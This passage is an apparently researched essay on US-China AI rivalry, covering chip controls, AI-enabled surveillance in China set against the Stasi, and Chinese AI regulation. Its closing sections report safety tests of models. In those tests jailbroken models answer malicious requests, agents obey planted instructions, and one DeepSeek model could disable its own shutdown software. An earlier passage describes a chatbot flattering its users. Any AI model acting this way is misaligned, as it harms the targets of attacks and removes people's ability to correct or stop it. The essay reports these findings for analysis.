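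The production figures support the defenders of the controls for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on memory made in China, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times China's whole domestic supply of memory would raise that share only to about 11 per cent in 2028. The longer trend is less favourable to Washington, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand.

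So both arguments may be right about different periods. The controls probably leave China with less compute this decade and a stronger chip industry in the next. Whether that helps the United States overall depends on how soon AI becomes important enough for a few years' delay to matter. People who expect superintelligence before 2030 tend to favour strict controls, while people who expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity, have more reason to worry about China's future chip industry.

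### Rare earths and Taiwan

The Soviet Union had little to withhold in retaliation for CoCom. In 1949 it cut US-bound exports of manganese and chrome, which steelmakers needed, but American companies found other suppliers. China has a much stronger hold over rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and factory machinery. It mines about 70 per cent of the world's supply and refines about 90 per cent.

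China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals in April 2025, days after Trump announced new tariffs. In May, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week. In October, China announced wider rules that would have covered foreign products containing as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths by value, an idea it borrowed from American chip controls. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. By the end of the month, the two governments had agreed to a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a measure extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on it.

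China's threat had therefore changed American export policy within three weeks, something the Soviet Union never managed with CoCom. But the argument about self-sufficiency also applies to rare earths. The metals are not especially scarce, and each Chinese restriction encourages other countries to open mines and refineries. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine. New refineries will take years to build, as will new chip factories in China.

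The dispute over Taiwan is more dangerous than the other two because it could lead to war. TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's, and nearly all of its leading factories are on the island. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out force. A treaty bound the United States to defend Taiwan from 1955 until it lapsed at the start of 1980, after Washington recognised Beijing. The United States still sells Taiwan weapons under a 1979 law, but the law does not commit it to fight.

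The closest Cold War equivalent to Taiwan was West Berlin, a democratic enclave inside East Germany that the Soviet Union blockaded in 1948 and 1949 and threatened again around 1961. Losing West Berlin would have hurt American prestige but not American industry, whereas an invasion or blockade of Taiwan could cut off the supply of new AI chips to the whole world. Some Taiwanese officials have described the island's chip factories as a "silicon shield", on the theory that China would not risk destroying something it needs. American export controls may have weakened that shield, because Chinese companies can no longer legally buy TSMC's best AI chips and so have less to lose if production stops. China would still suffer enormously from a war, through lost trade and perhaps American sanctions, so access to chips is unlikely to determine whether Beijing starts one.

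TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but its American factories still account for only a small share of its production. Until that share grows, a war over Taiwan would damage the American supply of AI chips more than the Chinese supply, and the United States could lose much of the advantage in compute that its export controls are meant to protect.

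## Does AI help authoritarian governments control their people?

China is far richer than the Soviet Union was, but it too is ruled by a communist party that watches its citizens closely. The Soviet Union and its allies needed enormous secret police forces for this surveillance. Evidence from Chinese cities suggests that AI makes it cheaper and helps police prevent some protests. The stronger claim that AI could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow is still a forecast.

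### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was unusually large even for the Soviet bloc. Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the archive that keeps the Stasi's files, puts its full-time staff at about 91,000 by the end, in a country of 16 million. That was one for every 175 people, while the KGB had roughly one for every 600. According to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), the Stasi also had about 189,000 informers in 1989. Together, staff and informers made up one in 57 East Germans. The same proportion of China's population today would be about 25 million people.

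Separate Stasi departments opened letters, tapped telephones, followed suspects, questioned prisoners and summarised the results for the leadership. The headquarters department for churches, culture and the "political underground" had 461 staff in autumn 1989, according to the Stasi archive's online collection, the Stasi-Mediathek. Just over 200 of them ran some 1,500 informers, about seven each. An officer had to meet each informer, write up the conversation and file it.

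The Stasi's budget was about 4 billion East German marks in 1989, a little over 1 per cent of state spending, but the damage to society was probably greater. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared places on either side of administrative borders within East Germany, where the density of spies differed. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on places trusted each other and public institutions less. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and owned fewer businesses.

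The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition but could not save the government, which lacked Soviet support and could not count on its own forces to fire on very large crowds. In May 1989 the Stasi listed 160 opposition groups, and that autumn the lawyer advising a new one, Democratic Awakening, was a Stasi informer. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The thousands of police and soldiers in the city did not shoot, and Moscow kept its own troops in their barracks. By December, citizens were occupying Stasi offices across the country.

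### What AI changes

AI can take over part of the work at each stage of surveillance, from gathering information to acting on it.

| Task | In East Germany | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Informers, opened letters, tapped telephones | Cameras, phones and online services record almost everyone |
| Identifying people | Officers followed suspects and compared photographs | Software matches faces in video with police records |
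| Predicting dissent | Analysts read reports and wrote summaries | Software flags people whose records fit a pattern |
| Censoring | Editors and party officials checked publications | Models read posts in bulk and judge their meaning |
| Responding | Officers warned, questioned or arrested people | Alerts tell police whom to visit, and digital passes can block travel |

The Stasi had to choose whom to watch, because every tapped call needed a listener. A digital system can record everyone and let police search the records later. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contract signed in 2018 by a city police department in China's Heilongjiang province. It called for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people, when the whole province had fewer than 40 million.

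Facial-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, chosen so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It then searches a database, such as one of identity-card photographs, for the closest match. A search that would have taken a Stasi officer weeks takes seconds, though poor light and awkward camera angles cause mistakes.

Predicting dissent is much harder, because few people ever organise a protest. Suppose a city of one million contains 100 future organisers, and software correctly flags 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. Its list will contain 90 organisers and about 10,000 other people. Being on the list would not prove guilt, but a government willing to question or detain 10,000 innocent people could still use the list.

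The authorities in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China that is home to more than 11 million Uyghurs, have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to predict who might be a threat. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's police app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours or having software such as WhatsApp on their phones. Many of these tests were simple rules that didn't need advanced AI. According to Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called education and training, and placed another 706 in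 criminal detention.

Anthropic cites Xinjiang as an example of repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". The technology clearly helped the police choose whom to detain, but the campaign also needed a huge number of people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised nearly 100,000 police and security jobs in the year from August 2016. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of Uyghur and other Muslim families. Officers entered much of the platform's data by hand. Xinjiang is therefore good evidence that computers can make a large security force more effective, but not that they can replace one.

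Digital systems can also carry out punishments. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in several rural banks planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Local officials turned the Covid health codes on more than 1,300 depositors' phones red, which barred them from public transport and most buildings. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials. The codes relied on ordinary databases, and officials chose to misuse them, but the system let a few people restrict the movements of more than a thousand others without sending anyone to their doors.

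### Language models as censors

Older censorship software searches for forbidden words, which Chinese internet users avoid with puns and codes, such as "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Companies have therefore needed large numbers of people to review posts. In 2018 the owner of the news app Toutiao promised to increase its team of reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can do more of this work than older software because they can process a sentence's meaning in context.

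In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts for a language model to sort by political sensitivity. The texts included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, and an old saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which can hint at the end of a ruler's power. A keyword filter would miss the saying. The leak did not reveal who built the system or how well it worked.

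Chatbots also give governments a new place to censor, because people now ask them questions they once typed into a search engine. Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard issued the next year, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. For a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. This shows that censorship has shaped the models, but not how much it changes what their users believe.

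There is less evidence about language models in policing. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs. In December 2025, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives money from the Australian and other governments, reported on Chinese work on models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. Such models could matter a good deal, because police have had to find loyal officers who can read those languages. But a proposal or research project doesn't show that police have a working system, and neither report measured any effect on dissent.

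### Can AI replace the enforcers?

Dictators depend on people to carry out their orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that this has limited repression, because "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". AI would have no such limits if its makers succeeded in making it obedient. Amodei's company, Anthropic, repeated the argument in its May 2026 paper calling for tighter controls on chips.

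Relying on people to enforce its rule limits a government, partly because they cost money. A state that wants to read everyone's mail must employ readers who could otherwise work in factories. AI is already weakening this limit. Enforcers can also refuse orders, as happened several times at the end of the Cold War. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

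A crackdown can go ahead even when an officer refuses to take part. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The leadership removed him, and other soldiers, including some from his own army, killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands. A government is in serious danger only when many enforcers refuse at once, or when each suspects that the others will.

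Today's AI mostly does the work of informers, censors and clerks. Governments still need people to make arrests and clear squares, and the most important factor in Leipzig and Moscow was that armed men held back. AI would remove that limit only if a government had machines that could use force without human cooperation.

Amodei predicts that a government may be able to follow every citizen with millions or billions of armed drones, and use AI to read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. He also fears AI companions that would get to know people over years and change their opinions, and a "virtual Bismarck" that would advise a ruler on strategy. These predictions assume millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which he thought could be as little as one or two years away. He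 acknowledges that surveillance on this scale does not yet exist, even in China.

Even then, a ruler would depend on the people who maintained the machines. A few hundred engineers are easier to pay well and watch closely than 91,000 officers, so Amodei is probably right that automation would make a ruler safer from mass refusal. But one disloyal engineer or foreign hacker could do far more damage to an automated system than one disloyal officer could do to the Stasi. The ruler would also have to trust the AI, and current training methods cannot guarantee that it is trustworthy.

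### Evidence from Chinese cities

Police buy equipment where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of cities might make facial recognition appear to cause protest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used a database of news reports to locate 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these events with contracts that police and other security agencies in each prefecture, the level of government below the province, had signed with facial-recognition companies.

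Unrest in a prefecture led to more purchases of surveillance technology in the next quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations and purchases of surveillance cameras by about 0.4.

To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects protest but does not depend on police budgets. They used a computer to pick out, from 18 measures such as rain, thunder and wind, the conditions that made local unrest more likely when people were protesting elsewhere in China. In that weather, unrest rose less where the police already had more facial recognition. Each additional standard deviation of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras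 alone had no detectable effect, so identifying people seems to have mattered more than filming them.

AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not have the same effect, which weakens the objection that prefectures that buy a lot of AI may simply be better governed. Taking police hiring into account also barely changed the result. Other differences could still matter because the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. A prefecture with a ruthless police chief might buy more software and also have better informers. The estimate is also imprecise, and its simplest version is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

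Their staffing figures support part of Amodei's argument. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. The opposite happened in Xinjiang, where the government was trying to subdue a whole population quickly. In ordinary Chinese cities, the technology seems to have replaced some human labour.

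The companies gained too. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 50 per cent. Some were for shops and other private customers. A likely reason is that police contracts gave companies access to huge collections of video for training their software. The word "AI-tocracy" refers to the resulting cycle, in which AI strengthens the government and the government's demand for control improves the AI. Beraja and colleagues see a precedent in Soviet aerospace, where a dictatorship paid generously for a technology that helped it hold power.

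Xu, who co-wrote the chatbot study, had argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from loyal citizens has to keep everyone reasonably content, for instance by paying for schools and clinics. A ruler who can identify opponents can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties before and after they joined the Golden Shield Project, a national police computer network begun around 2000. Counties with the new system spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. The network was much simpler than modern AI, but the study suggests that surveillance can also harm people who have no thought of protesting.

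### Selling surveillance abroad

The Stasi exported its methods by sending advisers and equipment to friendly governments such as those of Ethiopia and South Yemen. Chinese companies now sell surveillance systems, as do American and European ones. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. In systems for "smart cities", which often include networks of public cameras, Germany came second to China.

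Compared with its sales of other advanced technologies, such as robots, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales did not follow this pattern. IBM, Microsoft and Google have restricted some sales of surveillance AI since 2018, but Chinese and American sales already differed in this way before then. The average mature democracy still bought about twice as many systems from all suppliers as the average autocracy or weak democracy, so buying them is not in itself a sign of repression.

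When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country became 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. Unrest had no similar effect on purchases from the United States, or on mature democracies' purchases from China. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

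It is less clear whether the technology makes its buyers more repressive. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese systems during high unrest had larger declines in the fairness of their elections. Beraja and colleagues do not treat the purchases as the cause. A government that has decided to crack down may buy cameras, harass the opposition and rig the next election at the same time, and the researchers found that imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest. Buying American systems during unrest was associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain.

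They also found that of the 21 countries that had bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, only one later became a democracy, compared with five of the 23 that had bought less. The difference is striking but rests on six countries. If those six had been scattered at random between the two groups, the high buyers would have included at most one of them about one time in nine.

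### What the government cannot see

Chinese surveillance is less unified than descriptions of it often suggest. Local governments buy much of the equipment separately, from competing companies, and their databases do not always work together. ChinaFile, an American online magazine, examined about 76,000 procurement notices in 2020 and found many local governments still trying to combine systems bought over the years. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell police records on as many as a billion people, from a Shanghai database that had been left open to the internet for more than a year.

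Officials also have reasons to keep bad news out of the system. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, China built a network that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to Beijing, so that local leaders could not hide an outbreak. When Covid appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials told hospitals to check with them before reporting cases, which largely defeated the network's purpose. An official whose promotion depends on social calm has a similar reason to underreport discontent. Cameras and phone records can reveal some of what these officials hide, but only if someone in Beijing checks them.

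Citizens of authoritarian states hide their views, which damages the data that AI learns from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with data from Chinese social media. The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurately software detected posts to censor. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say what they thought. Adding posts from platforms outside China's control helped to correct the problem. People are less able to protect themselves from tracking, though, because they can't easily hide every journey, purchase and meeting.

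The effect of AI is also difficult to separate from that of ordinary policing, which China has expanded at the same time. Millions of neighbourhood workers each watch a few hundred households. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimated that around 1 per cent of China's population serve as informants, close to the East German rate of 1.2 per cent in 1989. Pei thinks this human network has done more than technology to keep the Communist Party secure. If he is right, AI supplements a human surveillance system similar to the Stasi's.

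In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in a locked-down part of Xinjiang's capital, Ürümqi, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down. Cameras and informants did not prevent the protests, which spread within days. Police then used phone location data, and reportedly facial recognition, to trace participants, and visited or telephoned them at home. The protests soon ended, but on 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions.

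## Do authoritarian states gain an advantage over their rivals from AI?

Surveillance can keep a government in power without making the country stronger than its rivals. East Germany watched its people more closely than almost any other state, yet it remained much poorer than West Germany and depended on Soviet troops for its defence. Many writers argue that AI will give authoritarian states an advantage over their rivals because these states can collect data without privacy limits, direct money to chosen industries, make companies work for the army and build quickly without lawsuits or protests. Americans once feared that the Soviet Union had similar advantages, but most of these were smaller than they believed.

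### Data from the state

The computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee has called data the new oil and China the new OPEC. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) cite his remark as an example of the common view that if AI depends on data, a country with more than a billion people and few limits on state surveillance should win.

The best evidence for this view comes from facial recognition. Developers need video of faces from many angles, and the Chinese police have more of it than any company. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) compared companies that had all won police contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the local government had already bought more high-resolution cameras than the median prefecture. Any police contract can bring a company money and prestige, so a difference between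 companies with data-rich contracts and the others should mostly reflect the data.

Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products than companies with data-poor ones, and also produced more software for the government. The two groups had been developing at similar rates before the contracts. The result held without Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most, and after adjusting for contract value and local wealth. Companies also bid less for data-rich contracts, as one would expect if they valued the data.

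The study counted products without measuring their quality, and it compared Chinese companies with each other, not with foreign ones. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, Yang says that facial-recognition companies have done well in China but struggled in the United States and Europe, where privacy rules deny them data. But NEC of Japan and Idemia of France have ranked at or near the top of the US government's accuracy tests, so companies in democracies can build very accurate systems too.

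The advantage does not carry over well to language models, which learn mostly from websites, books and computer code, and very little from street video. Developers in both countries can download Common Crawl, a widely used free archive of the web that is more than 40 per cent English and only about 5 per cent Chinese. Chinese companies have also sought data from the United States, including through distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Anthropic lists plentiful data among Chinese companies' strengths and sees compute as their main constraint.

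Government data could matter more in other fields. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman suggest health records and satellite images as examples, but democracies hold large collections of both. Britain's National Health Service has records on nearly everyone in the country. A democracy could let companies train AI on such data under strict rules, so part of China's advantage comes from policy choices that other governments could make.

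### Money, companies and the army

Beijing can support an industry for years before it makes a profit, as it did with solar panels and electric cars, in which Chinese companies now lead the world. The House committee describes the spread of cheap Chinese AI models as a strategy backed by state money. But officials also choose badly. The Wuhan company Hongxin Semiconductor won local government support for chip factories expected to cost almost $20 billion, but it collapsed in 2020 and 2021 before producing any chips. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a private hedge fund.

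The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a state too powerful for society to restrain eventually discourages innovation. Bequelin (2026) notes in *Shooting the Suns* that China has grown very rapidly without the independent civil society that their theory requires. One of his examples suggests that this is partly because the Communist Party allowed a great deal of private enterprise while keeping its monopoly on politics. In 1984, engineers founded China's first private computer company, which soon overtook state-led efforts to write software for entering Chinese characters. The Party can also withdraw that freedom. Starting in late 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Alibaba's finance affiliate and fined several large technology companies, and the industry lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

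Chinese companies also have little power to refuse to work with the army. A 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work, and a policy called military-civil fusion pushes companies and universities to share technology with the PLA. American companies can refuse military work, as Google did when it let its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, expire after thousands of employees protested in 2018. The Pentagon then found other companies to continue the programme.

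The PLA is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles, according to Anthropic. CNAS's 2026 report *Red Lines*, in a Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu, says leading Chinese models can support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses have so far prevented wide deployment. Companies also lose business by working for the army. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist for helping to modernise the Chinese military, restricting the company's access to American technology.

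Armies also need commanders who can use new technology well, and dictators often prefer loyal commanders to able ones. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge found that governments afraid of coups tend to promote officers for loyalty, limit joint training and keep decisions at the top, which makes their armies fight worse. AI might appeal to such a ruler because it could make him less dependent on officers who might stage a coup. But if an enemy jammed the army's communications, officers who had never learned to act on their own would struggle. Xi Jinping has removed many senior commanders since 2023, which suggests that he does not fully trust China's military leaders.

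Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, understood earlier than most American officers that computers and sensors would transform conventional war. According to the journalist Leslie Gelb, Ogarkov said in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one. China has already had its economic revolution. It makes most of the world's computers and phones, and ordinary people there use them all day.

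### Harari, Hayek and the planned economy

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that democracies beat dictatorships in the twentieth century because they processed information better. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people, while the Soviet Union concentrated them in Moscow, where nobody could process the information fast enough. Harari thought AI could reverse this advantage, because it can handle vast amounts of information in one place and usually improves with more data. A government that ignored privacy and pooled the medical records of a billion people should be able to train better software than one with partial records on a million.

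The economist Friedrich Hayek explained the weakness of central planning differently. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is unreliable. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though few know why.

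Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in 1967 that an electronic computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. This was far too optimistic. The Soviet economy made more than 10 million different products, and balancing them meant solving an equation for each one. The standard method takes about n³/3 steps for n equations, or roughly 3 × 10²⁰ steps for 10 million equations. The BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the day, performed about a million steps a second and would have needed about ten million years. The fastest supercomputers of 2025 could perform that many steps in about three minutes.

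Faster computers can solve Lange's equations, but they don't give planners the information Hayek said they lacked. The equations require accurate figures for what each factory can produce, and Soviet managers had reason to understate them because their bonuses depended on beating the plan. Some information, such as whether customers will like a new product, doesn't exist until someone tries selling it. Phones, sensors and payment records now capture much that Hayek thought no planner could collect, so Harari's case is stronger than Lange's was. But AI also makes decentralised economies better at processing information, because shopkeepers and small manufacturers can use it. Harari's later book *Nexus* (2024) gives more attention to the dangers for dictators, who cannot control an algorithm through fear and may come to depend on it.

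The Soviet Union considered building a system much like the one Harari imagined. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network, later known as OGAS. A centre in Moscow would connect to about 200 others in large cities, and through them to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, so that planners could follow the whole economy in near real time. That October Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might be running entire industries with "self-teaching computers".

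Glushkov expected OGAS to cost at least 20 billion roubles over 15 years. In October 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full network. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, had opposed it, apparently because it would have strengthened a rival agency. Ministries then built separate systems that could not exchange data. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blames this rivalry between institutions more than Soviet technology. A central network depends on officials sharing information, but Soviet officials drew power from withholding it. China's fragmented police databases suggest that Chinese officials also tend to withhold information.

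Western economists overestimated the planned economy too. Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading American textbook, suggested in its 1961 edition that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition moved the date to between 2002 and 2012. The 1961 calculation was reasonable if growth continued, since an economy half the size of its rival, growing at 6 per cent a year against 3.5 per cent, catches up in 29 years. But much Soviet growth came from moving people off farms and building more factories, and the supply of spare workers eventually ran out. By the 1980s the Soviet economy was growing at about 2 per cent a year, more slowly than the American one.

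The Soviet state did best when it had a clear goal and could spend almost without limit, as with the atomic bomb and Sputnik, but it was bad at getting new technology into ordinary factories. An authoritarian government might therefore do well if AI competition comes down to one enormous project, and worse if it depends on spreading the technology through the economy. China does not fit this pattern neatly, because markets set most of its prices and private companies build its best models. The introduction to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes Chinese companies as arguably ahead in putting AI to work in industry, where the Soviet Union was weakest.

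### Dictators and bad information

Harari's argument depends on the centre receiving true information. Farrell and colleagues think AI could make dictators more deluded because the information they receive is often false. Machine-learning systems improve by comparing their predictions with results. In a democracy, journalists, voters and courts can reveal that a system has gone wrong, though often late. In a dictatorship, people hide their opinions and officials report success. Software trained on those reports reproduces the official picture. The ruler acts on it, officials report that the action worked, and the next version of the software is trained on that report too.

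In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, Communist Party leaders demanded record harvests, and local officials responded with inflated reports. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million, and took grain from villages based on the false reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. An AI model trained on the same reports would have recommended more of the farming methods that had supposedly worked.

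How far AI would worsen such errors depends on how quickly events expose them. Engineers can soon see whether a program runs or a missile hits its target, whatever the party line is. This may be why Chinese models are within months of American ones at mathematics and programming but give less accurate answers about Chinese politics. Predictions about public loyalty or an enemy's will to fight are much harder to check, because the ruler may learn the truth only after acting.

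Rulers also know that their subordinates lie, and they look for other evidence. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that he judged his province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because the official output figures were unreliable. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared many countries' official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 3 per cent would be reported as about 4 per cent. AI that combined satellite images with payments and sensor readings could leave a dictator better informed than before.

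Some dictators, however, make it dangerous to tell them the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, explains this with a mathematical model that does not involve AI. Repression protects a ruler in the short term but makes losing power more dangerous. The ruler then chooses advisers for loyalty over competence, and they are less likely to prevent a disastrous decision. An AI adviser might break this cycle because it has no career to protect, but its developers could protect their own careers by training it to say what the ruler wants to hear.

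Flattery is a problem in democracies as well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it agreed with users too readily. A chatbot could flatter a president in the same way, but opponents and journalists are free to disagree with the president in public.

*Spirals of Delusion* predicts that AI will lead dictators into bad decisions, but no public evidence shows that this has happened. The most direct support for the prediction is Eddie Yang's study of censorship software. However, foreign data partly corrected the software's errors in that study, so a government willing to use such data could limit the damage.

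### What "unconstrained" means

Chinese companies are much more constrained in their use of AI than the Chinese police, though people who fear an authoritarian advantage often say that China uses AI "unconstrained". According to DLA Piper's legal guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the country has no single AI law but regulates different kinds of AI separately. The rules for chatbots and other generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications that use models already on file, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026).

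These rules can delay products. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not release it to the public until the end of August. Companies must also limit political content, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Enforcement became stricter in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). That July, the authorities announced that they had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in a single campaign, the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reported.

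Privacy law limits companies too. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data rules. The police face far weaker limits, and no independent court or newspaper can hold them to account. A Chinese company may therefore be less free than an American one to decide what its chatbot says, but the Chinese state can use AI against its citizens much more freely.

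The rules are expanding beyond censorship and data. *China's new AI rules*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes newer measures on ethics, AI agents and companion chatbots. On 3 November 2026 an official of China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering a model's whole life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Companies would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but would also get transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes" in which to experiment.

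### How safe are Chinese models?

China's rules have so far required less testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons than for forbidden speech. They do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government, according to the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

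The best-known comparison with American models comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The testers used a common jailbreak, wording that tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider, for example by sending phishing emails.

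CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". It therefore had a political interest in the outcome, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI ran the models itself and did not test DeepSeek's own service, which may have extra filters. But anyone can download the models and run them without those filters, so CAISI's method realistically shows what a criminal could do.

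Safeguards on newer Chinese models have improved unevenly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 malicious cyberattack requests, even with a public jailbreak, and that no publicly known attack could hijack it. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive cyber operations. These tests differed from the one that produced the 94 per cent figure, so they cannot show exactly how much safety has improved.

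Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, released safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. ChinAI notes that the institute anonymizes most of its results. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group judged DeepSeek's latest model safer than earlier ones but found that it could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

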